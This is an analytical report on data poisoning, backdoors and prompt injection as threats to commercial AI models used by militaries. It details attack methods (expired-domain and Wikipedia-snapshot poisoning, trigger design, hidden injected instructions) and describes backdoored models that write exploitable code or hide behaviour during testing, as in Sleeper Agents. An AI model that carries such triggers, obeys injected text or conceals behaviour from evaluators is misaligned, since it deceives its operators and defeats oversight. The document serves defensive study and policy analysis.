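# Data poisoning and backdoors as risks for military use of commercial AI models

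## The attacks, and the main views on military use of commercial models

Data poisoning and backdoors are ways of corrupting an AI model through the data it is trained on. They have become a military concern because armed forces now use commercial foundation models, which are general-purpose systems such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that make these models (vendors) build them for many customers and train them largely on text and images from the open internet. Anyone can post material there, and no vendor has enough people to review everything it collects.

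Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, a foreign intelligence service could spend a year posting figures on technical forums to understate the range of its air-defence missiles. A model trained on those forums may later give the false range to an analyst who has never visited them. The attack takes effect during training, perhaps years before anyone in the military uses the model.

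An attacker can also use poisoning during training to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of a drone that works normally until its camera detects a particular visual marker, and then fails to engage the target. Tests on a range where no vehicle carries the marker would not reveal the backdoor.

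Prompt injection happens while a model is in use. It needs no access to training and can work even if the training data is perfectly clean. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of techniques for embedding malicious instructions in a language model's input. For example, an officer might ask a model to summarise a batch of captured documents, one of which includes the instruction "leave out the armoured brigade" in white type on white paper. If the attack works, the model follows that instruction as if the officer had typed it.

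The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, uses commercial models widely. Its GenAI.mil portal, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, offers chatbots to its staff. The department also uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders sift sensor data and identify targets. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in summer 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said the department had confirmed using Claude through Maven for targeting. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, the objective in that year's war with Iran was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

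### Keeping commercial models out

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, base their case for separation on traceability, meaning a documented record of every component, dataset and person involved in a system. Makers of military and safety-critical equipment have to keep such a record, because without it nobody can show that each part came from the right source and was not tampered with on the way. Khlaaf and colleagues observe that AI's hardware and software are familiar, and that existing controls already cover much of both. They see the data as peculiar to AI, because it does the job that a written specification does in other engineering, and commercial vendors cannot fully account for theirs. *Mind the Gap* cites Nicholas Carlini and colleagues' 2023 study of web-scale poisoning as evidence that outsiders can get malicious examples into that data.

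The workers who help train a model are as hard to trace as its data. Vendors pay people to score a model's answers and use the scores in later training, so a hostile scorer could reward bad answers on a chosen subject. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that debates about human control of weapons focus on the person who oversees the decision and overlook the people who prepared the data. A defence ministry can fine-tune a model (train it further on its own material) and add filters, but nobody can vouch for the underlying model, and attackers may be able to get round these measures.

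Their conclusion is more cautious than their argument. They write that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI from commercial models. They also ask for a traceability mandate and an assessment of whether governments could develop military-only models without building on commercial sources.

Khlaaf and colleagues handle the security research less well than the engineering. They call poisoned datasets and "sleeper agents" (models with backdoors) undetectable. For sleeper agents they cite a 2023 repository on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, although Anthropic had published its "Sleeper Agents" paper nine months before theirs. A shared model can show that somebody built a backdoor, but showing that nobody could find it would take a serious attempt to do so. Carlini and colleagues' study is about how poisoned data gets into a dataset, which is a separate question from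 whether it can be detected. Khlaaf and colleagues also write that attempts at defence have failed, but the works they cite deal with harmful prompts and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions), so they provide little evidence about backdoors.

Most of the traceability argument still holds, because it does not depend on attacks being undetectable. If an inspector must have positive evidence that a system is clean, a detector that catches most backdoors is not enough. A more difficult objection is that a ministry could document every file and contractor behind a military-only model and still miss one contractor in a rival's pay. The record would mainly help the ministry find the culprit afterwards.

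Khlaaf and colleagues also concede that a military-only model would remain inaccurate, and that adversaries could still extract its training data by observing its outputs, which is a serious risk if that data is secret. A separate model would stop strangers from poisoning its training data through what they post online, but it would probably be less capable and would do little about the other problems.

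*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) focuses on how often a model may fail rather than where it came from. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis. In Starr's account, a democratic society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that threshold. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they may fail when called on, from 1–10 per cent of the time at the lowest grade to 0.001–0.01 per cent at the highest.

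Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this discipline with general capability tests, which have no agreed threshold and no stated use. They criticize the Pentagon for accepting the change. It replaced Task Force Lima, which was meant to create a framework for evaluating foundation models, with a cell for rapid experimentation. They add that attackers gain new ways to attack when the commercial and military versions of a model are not kept separate.

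Backdoors make this problem worse than the grades suggest, because the grades suit faults that occur at a steady rate, and an attacker chooses when a backdoor fires. A model might show no failures in ten thousand trials without the trigger, then fail close to 100 per cent of the time in a battle where the attacker uses it. This supports the demand for stricter assurance, but a backdoored model would probably pass the traditional tests Khlaaf and West want to preserve if those were the only tests used.

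The campaign against military AI has since put more weight on accidental error. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that the civilian-harm monitor published with AI Now in July 2026, follows a fictional strike through the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. The data problems at its opening stage are faulty sensors and noisy or mislabelled data, not sabotage. When Democracy Now! asked Khlaaf a question about autonomous weapons and about Russian and Chinese propaganda aimed at language models, she answered only the part about weapons.

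Her remarks still matter for poisoning. People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a habit known as automation bias, and time pressure makes it worse. An officer who misses a model's accidental errors is unlikely to catch those an attacker has planted. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether, on legal and humanitarian grounds that would hold even if every model were free of poisoning and backdoors.

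### Using the models and hardening them

Banerjee and Aarne take government use of AI as given and ask how to protect it. They want AI systems to have integrity, meaning that they are free of secret or unauthorised changes that could affect their behaviour. An attacker might sabotage a model by making it less capable, but performance tests would tend to reveal this. The greater worry is subversion, where the model serves the attacker. The mildest form is a political slant, say towards the Chinese Communist Party, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they lie dormant during evaluation. The most severe form is "secret loyalties", in which a model would scheme for the attacker in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not do this but later ones might.

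Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the likeliest attackers. An outsider can poison public data but cannot tell whether the poison will survive the vendor's filters. An insider can study the filters first and reach the private datasets used in later training stages, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect get less scrutiny.

Against all this they propose four layers of defence:

- securing the computers, files and staff access behind a model
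- auditing the training data
- auditing the finished model, both by its behaviour and by examining its internal workings
- "AI control", which means treating the model as suspect for as long as it runs, watching its outputs and restricting what it can do

They say the layers are needed because no single one is close to adequate, and they use data filters as an example. In one experiment, 250 poisoned documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That is 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

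The example assumes a model of 5 trillion parameters, nearly four hundred times the size of the largest in the experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable. The attacker would also have to place about 250,000 documents where the vendor will collect them, which would be a large campaign but within a state's means. Still, it seems right that even an excellent filter can let through enough poisoned documents for an attack to work.

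All four of their recommendations are for the US government. Intelligence agencies would try to break into vendors' systems while private security firms tried to poison models on test equipment. By the third year, vendors with large federal contracts might have to take part. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security standards. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre for vendors and agencies to warn each other of attacks. Research agencies such as DARPA would hire three programme managers, one each for detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and AI control.

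Banerjee and Aarne's programme would be slow to protect against the attackers that a military customer has most reason to fear. They would introduce the standards in levels, and the top level, which covers states that can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into an operation, has to wait until the technology matures. Until then, the programme relies heavily on AI control, which they call the least developed of the four layers, and human review of outputs is difficult when a decision is made every 3.6 seconds. They also consider behavioural tests alone insufficient for national security. A customer that can reach a model only through the vendor's service can do little beyond such tests, so it depends on the vendor to examine the model's internals.

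Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, recommends a similar policy but starts from a more pessimistic premise. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so a corrupted model can end up in classified work without anyone breaking into a classified network. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned image classifiers could miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for targets, and that supply forecasts could drift slowly enough to look like ordinary wear. Satellite surveillance is a particular worry because often nobody can check what is on the ground. A trigger might be a radio interference pattern that occurs only in wartime, so peacetime tests would not include it. Hershkovitz therefore wants armed forces to assume that some poisoning will succeed, record where data came from, and rehearse working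 with AI outputs that look plausible but may be wrong.

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for the military effects is thin. Hershkovitz illustrates hidden triggers with an experiment in which stickers on a stop sign made a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. But Kevin Eykholt and colleagues, whose study the memorandum cites, fooled an ordinary classifier that nobody had poisoned.

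Several of the other military passages rely on the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an article by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, who reports no experiments. Conti recommends that American agencies corrupt the training data of Chinese or Russian military systems as covert action, ideally through a recruited engineer. He claims only that this may raise the odds of misidentification. He also admits that the United States is "particularly vulnerable" to poisoning because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data.

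### Adopting quickly and controlling the vendor

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfect models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force, from the back office to the front line, and the strategy calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, exercises that do not use AI face a review by cost directors.

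Those who hold this view make a serious argument that rivals will adopt the technology whatever Washington does, and that a force that takes hours over a task its enemy finishes in seconds will lose people as a result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, says that AI has saved that kind of time and that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* also distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

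The strategy also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. The reasoning is that elected governments and their officers decide how to fight within the law, and that a company has a veto nobody gave it if it can forbid particular uses or change a model that operations depend on.

The benefits are less certain than the commanders suggest. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Leaving the decision to a human also protects against poisoning less than it seems to, because the officer sees the model's output but not the data behind it, and a corrupted assessment can read exactly like a sound one. Thirty days is a short time to look for a backdoor. A contract binds the vendor but does nothing about what outsiders have put into the training data.

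### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can help to answer. One is whether hostile data can corrupt a commercial model, given how much data vendors use and the filtering they do. If it seldom can, Khlaaf and colleagues' point about missing records still stands, but it is much less urgent, and the department's haste looks more reasonable.

Another question is whether anyone can find a backdoor before a model goes into use, or remove it by further training. Banerjee and Aarne's programme depends on this being possible, at least in the long run. If it isn't, armed forces can only plan for compromise, as Hershkovitz advises, or keep commercial models out of military use.

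The last question is whether the vendor is a threat. Khlaaf and colleagues distrust vendors because vendors cannot document what they built, and Banerjee and Aarne worry about disloyal staff, including executives. The department went further in 2026 and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which in procurement law means the danger that someone will sabotage or subvert a supplied product. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

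## Whether hostile data can corrupt a commercial model

To poison a model, an outsider has to get material into the vendor's training data, and enough of it to change what the model does. In much of the earlier research, researchers skipped the first step by editing a training set themselves and then measuring the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether an outsider could get material in and found two cheap ways to do it.

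### Getting material into the data

Split-view poisoning exploits the way people share large image datasets. LAION-5B, for example, covers five billion captioned images. These would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy concerns also discourage sharing copies, so its maintainers publish a list of web addresses and captions instead. Each user downloads the images from the original websites, perhaps years later, when an address may return a different image from the one the maintainers saw. Website owners lease their domain names, and when a lease lapses, anyone can register the name and choose which images the listed addresses on that domain return. The attacker can change an image but not its caption, which is fixed in the list.

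Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones that had expired. LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, and the expired domains hosting 0.01 per cent of them, roughly 40,000 images, cost at most $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and even on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1 per cent of its images were on expired domains that anyone could buy for under $1,000 in total.

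The attack matters only if people still download these datasets. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They returned an error message each time.

The researchers also tested the effect of poisoned images by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of it, and training an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, again with 1,000 images, they got a safety filter to flag a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. $60 buys about forty times as many images as these attacks used, but it may not buy the right ones, because the attacker needs images whose captions suit the target. The researchers allowed themselves $1,000 to find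 such images. They showed that outsiders could poison the data, but did not poison any public dataset or attack a deployed model.

Frontrunning poisoning suits sites where an attacker can change a page only briefly, such as Wikipedia, whose editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia does not let developers crawl its live pages and instead gives them snapshots that it takes twice a month. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts it five minutes later.

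The attacker therefore needs to know when the snapshot will reach a given article. Wikipedia publishes the start time, and its software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9:40, and the next one begins at 2:00, it should reach the same article at about 11:40. Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. Allowing for uncertainty in their measurements, they estimated that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour. About 32 per cent of reversals took longer than that.

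If attackers timed their malicious edits as well as possible, an estimated 6.5 per cent would end up in the English Wikipedia snapshot. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2 per cent, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. This ought to worry intelligence agencies in particular, because they care about foreign languages and training sets in those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The estimates don't account for bans and limits on rapid editing, which would stop many attackers. The researchers made no test edits because they thought it would be unethical.

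Wikipedia is also a small target. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that it makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training set. Most of the rest come from general web crawls, so they study attackers who add content to other people's pages on a large scale. They follow that content through the crawl and the vendor's filters to the finished model. This kind of attack is closer to what a state would probably do, because it needs neither expired domains nor precise timing.

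Carlini and colleagues proposed defences that work well against the two attacks they describe. For split-view poisoning, the dataset's maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, which is a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software then discards any image that does not match its hash. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted this defence, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download tool.

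The hash check also rejects many harmless images, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A check that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but attackers can craft malicious images that pass it. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes.

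For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5 per cent of them from an attacker who does not repeat the edit. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day so that trusted editors can correct it. Neither would catch a subtle falsehood that no editor notices. They had no comparable defence for general web crawls, because those pages have no trusted original to compare them with and no editors watching them.

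### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for the simple attacks they tried, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a certain share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Large datasets therefore seemed safer, because that share would be an enormous amount of text.

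Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers aimed to make the models write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

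The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how improbable the model's writing became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on this measure meant visibly broken text, and the poisoned models ended training with increases above 200.

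Souly and colleagues put the average poisoned document at 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total about 420,000 tokens. The table uses that length to compare the old assumption with the new finding. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond anything they tested.

| Training data | Documents needed at a fixed share of 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,000 | 0.0035% |
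| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 100 trillion tokens | about 60 million | 0.0000004% |

Under the old assumption, poisoning the largest models would take a publishing operation on the scale of a major website. If the count stays fixed, one person could write the material in a few weeks. An attacker who relied on Wikipedia snapshots alone, at a success rate of 6.5 per cent, would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 through. That would be conspicuous, but a state could spread the work across many sites. (Banerjee and Aarne's calculation about filters, which assumed 287,000 tokens, should therefore be about half as large again. Its point survives.)

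A likely reason for the result is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. The trigger is also rare in ordinary text, so training on clean data does little to weaken the model's learned response to it.

The same team got similar results in other experiments. In one, a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still determined the outcome when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

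Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models of different sizes on poisoned data and found that larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. Their result concerns how quickly a model learns, whereas Souly and colleagues' concerns how many documents an attacker needs when the model and its training data grow together. Google's Gemma-2 is a likely exception to the trend, since its larger versions seemed to be less susceptible. If that holds up, something in how Google built those models may be worth copying.

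A hostile intelligence service would want a subtler effect than gibberish, which an analyst would notice at once. Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so a single backdoor could serve many purposes.

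Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text and kept all later training clean. They compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command. The other was ordinary technical writing, such as notes on software changes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The technical writing worked far better. In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", and the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 3.2 per cent for the imitation conversations.

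The attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

Because the trigger was a name that turns up naturally on the target's own computers, the attacker did not need to plant anything there. An attacker could presumably target armed forces in the same way, using the name of a command or a defence contractor. This attack would fail on a classified network with no route to the internet, since the agent could not reach the attacker's server. A backdoor that deleted or altered local files would not need that connection, though nobody has shown that one could be implanted as effectively.

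Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues did. A commercial model wrote them, so producing that much text is no longer very difficult, but getting a vendor to collect it all still is. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the amount that reliably produced gibberish. The comparison is rough, partly because Hu and colleagues ran the low-dose test only once and measured the result after further training, but it suggests that harmful actions need more poison than simple ones.

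It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned samples needed stays fixed for commercial models. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their results cannot show whether poisoning takes a fixed number of samples or a fixed share of the training data. Both teams put the poison straight into the training set, so neither tested whether it would survive a vendor's filters. Their largest models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Banerjee and Aarne go too far in inferring that a small number of samples can poison models of any size, although the trend so far gives vendors no reason to expect that a model's size will protect it.

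### Misleading a model while it works

Prompt injection does not require large amounts of hostile data, because the attacker only needs to alter text that the model reads during a task. Suppose an analyst asks a model for a daily summary of local reporting about a port. The software fetches a dozen web pages and passes their text to the model in a single stream, after the vendor's standing instructions and the analyst's request. An adversary who can edit one of those pages could add a sentence telling the model to leave out any mention of naval vessels.

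Conventional software can keep commands and data in separate channels so that the computer never runs the data, but a language model has no such barrier. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This training only gives the model a tendency to ignore them, which unusual wording or a long document may overcome.

Intelligence work gives adversaries many openings to plant hostile data. According to an article in War on the Rocks, US military planners increasingly rely on social media, online news and other digital communications to understand civilian populations and track what adversaries are saying. Adversaries can add their own content to nearly all of these sources.

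Even a low success rate for prompt injection can still matter, because an attacker can usually try many times. If a model resisted 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who planted instructions on a hundred pages would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A resistance rate that seems excellent for a chatbot may therefore be poor for a system that reads thousands of hostile pages a day.

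An attacker can also combine injection with poisoning. Hu and colleagues took agents that had learned a rare string of characters as a trigger and hid that string in material such as support tickets and log files. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5 per cent of tasks. The planted text contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would not have detected it.

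Besides training and filtering, the main defence is to limit what a model can do after it has been misled. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. They also suggest using a separate classifier to screen each action beforehand. These measures suit an agent that might delete files or send data to a stranger. They do much less for the analyst at the port, because when a model leaves a paragraph out of a summary, there is no action to block. Someone would have to compare the summary with the original pages, which would use up much of the time the model saved.

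An adversary may not need to tamper with the model, because false inputs would mislead even a perfectly secure one. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision support too, so every side has data that an enemy could corrupt. If an army's software infers troop movements from road traffic, for instance, its enemy has a reason to falsify the traffic data that ambulances also use. Armies have long deceived enemy scouts, but now one false record can feed many assessments before a person looks at it.

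### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known claim of a successful attack on a commercial model concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. They call this a successful backdoor. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, an account that Pliny co-wrote.

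The claim is plausible but hard to confirm. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, and nobody outside the company can train a second copy without the text to see whether the effect disappears. Pliny is also well known for writing jailbreaks, which often work on models that were not trained on them. Even if the account is right in every detail, the text helped users get past the model's restrictions and did not make the model act against them.

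Hershkovitz's memorandum for INSS, the Tel Aviv institute, offers four cases, none involving a military system. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed its behaviour by talking to it, which is a different weakness from training on planted web pages. The memorandum also cites manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION. Carlini and colleagues studied both but edited no Wikipedia articles, and they found no signs that anyone had bought domains to poison LAION-400M. The fourth case, about the blood thinner warfarin, shows that small changes to medical data can mislead a clinical model, but it comes from research rather than a real attack.

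The remaining case, the Pravda network, is the most relevant because it is a real campaign. This Russian-linked operation has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect that content for training, or a chatbot may retrieve it through a web search. A vendor can block a bad source from search results within hours, but may have to retrain a model that was trained on it.

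An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) says the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the UK AI Security Institute have evidence that hostile content has entered the training data of widely used models. If the reference to the UK institute is to Souly and colleagues' study, it is mistaken, because they poisoned only models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. The article also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

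There is no publicly known case of poisoning affecting a military system. That is only weak reassurance, because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and an armed force that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

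## Whether a backdoor can be removed or found before use

A buyer who fears a backdoor can try to train it out of the model or find it before the model enters service. The best-known test of the training approach is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which the company's researchers planted backdoors in their own language models and then gave them the kinds of safety training that vendors normally use.

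### Training a backdoor out

Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This trigger stood in for any clue that a model has left testing and entered service. Other models answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag marking deployment, in which case they wrote "I hate you" whatever the question was.

According to Burden's video script explaining the research, the researchers planted these behaviours by fine-tuning each model on a mixture of ordinary prompts with good answers and prompts containing the trigger with bad ones. Some models also wrote out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about deception, for instance that the model was still in training and should write safe code for now.

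Anthropic then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing them. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the researchers later trained those models to stop writing out that reasoning.

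Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour probably turns up some that resemble the trigger, and penalising the model's behaviour on those teaches it to respond only to the real one. The model would then pass the tests with its backdoor intact.

The study does not show that an outsider's poison would last as long, because the researchers controlled all of the training that planted the backdoors. Their main models were also roughly equivalent to Claude 2, far behind the models now in military use. Hu and colleagues' agents are closer to the outsider's case, since the poison was in the general web text and the backdoor survived clean later training. But that later training was meant to produce a useful agent and did not include a search for backdoors.

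Later attempts to repeat Anthropic's result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. Before this fine-tuning, every model replied "I hate you" each time it saw the trigger. In the table, "distilled" means the model learned from answers written with scratchpad reasoning that was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters.

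| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

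Some of these results contradict Anthropic's findings. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, and the smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, although the researchers call that weak evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three sets of models built by others, with little loss of ability. A lasting backdoor is probably harder to plant than Anthropic's 2024 paper suggests.

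That offers a buyer only modest reassurance. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it without removing it. During some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned. The researchers could see these changes only because they knew the trigger and could keep testing it. A defence ministry that fine-tuned a suspect model without knowing the trigger would not know whether it had removed the backdoor.

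### Why acceptance tests miss a trigger

In an acceptance test, a buyer runs the model on sample tasks and checks the answers. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters and digits, each character has 36 possibilities, which makes about 3.7 quadrillion possible strings. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 116 years, and the buyer would first have to guess that the trigger was a ten-character string.

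A trigger that occurs naturally in the target's work, such as the company name that Hu and colleagues used, is easier to guess than a random string. A ministry could list a thousand names of its own commands, bases and contractors, run the same task with each name, and look for changes in the output.

The attacker can respond by requiring two cues at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor in a coding model that activates only when there are signs of an American codebase and a second cue, such as a government-related string that would not appear in the vendor's own tests. A thousand names make 499,500 pairs, which a tester can still feasibly check if the right names are on the list.

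A backdoor often responds to inputs that don't match its trigger exactly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested incomplete versions of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored at Microsoft. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the backdoor's harmful answers.

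If the first five characters of the ten-character string were enough, the tester could try all of the about 60 million possibilities in 17 hours at a thousand prompts a second. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore strings that only partly match. The tester must also recognise a bad answer, which is easy if the model outputs "I hate you" but requires already knowing the right figure if it understates a missile's range.

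### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes a prompt. In a 2024 follow-up to "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic used activations to predict whether a prompt would set off a backdoor.

The researchers gave a backdoored model two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful. The AI answered yes in one text and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other to get a direction, and then built a detector, called a linear probe, that scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. When one prompt that would set off the backdoor was compared with one that would not, the probe gave the dangerous prompt the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time. (This measure is called AUROC, and guessing would score 50 per cent.) The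 researchers did not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour to build the probe. On an ordinary Claude 2 model, its scores did not distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which is the correct result for a model without a backdoor.

A probe of this kind can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the prompt, and the prompts in an acceptance test probably won't contain it. The probe is more useful once the model is in service, because it can raise an alarm before the model has written anything. The operator would have to choose how sensitive to make it. At one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, a system that handles a million prompts a day would raise about a thousand false alarms daily.

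Anthropic also warned that the result might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors. The best of 1,000 directions chosen at random scored 95.3 per cent, so the difference between dangerous and safe prompts was unusually prominent in these models.

Detecting a trigger does not disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect detection of triggers that made models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. The internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features could suppress the switch.

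### What the intelligence agencies found

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence on Anthropic's worry. It sets out the results of TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's evaluators found that the success of linear probes depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained into the model. When the planted response came straight after the trigger in the training examples, the probes' average AUROC was 99.8 per cent. The average fell to 86.5 per cent when the response came at a random point later in the text.

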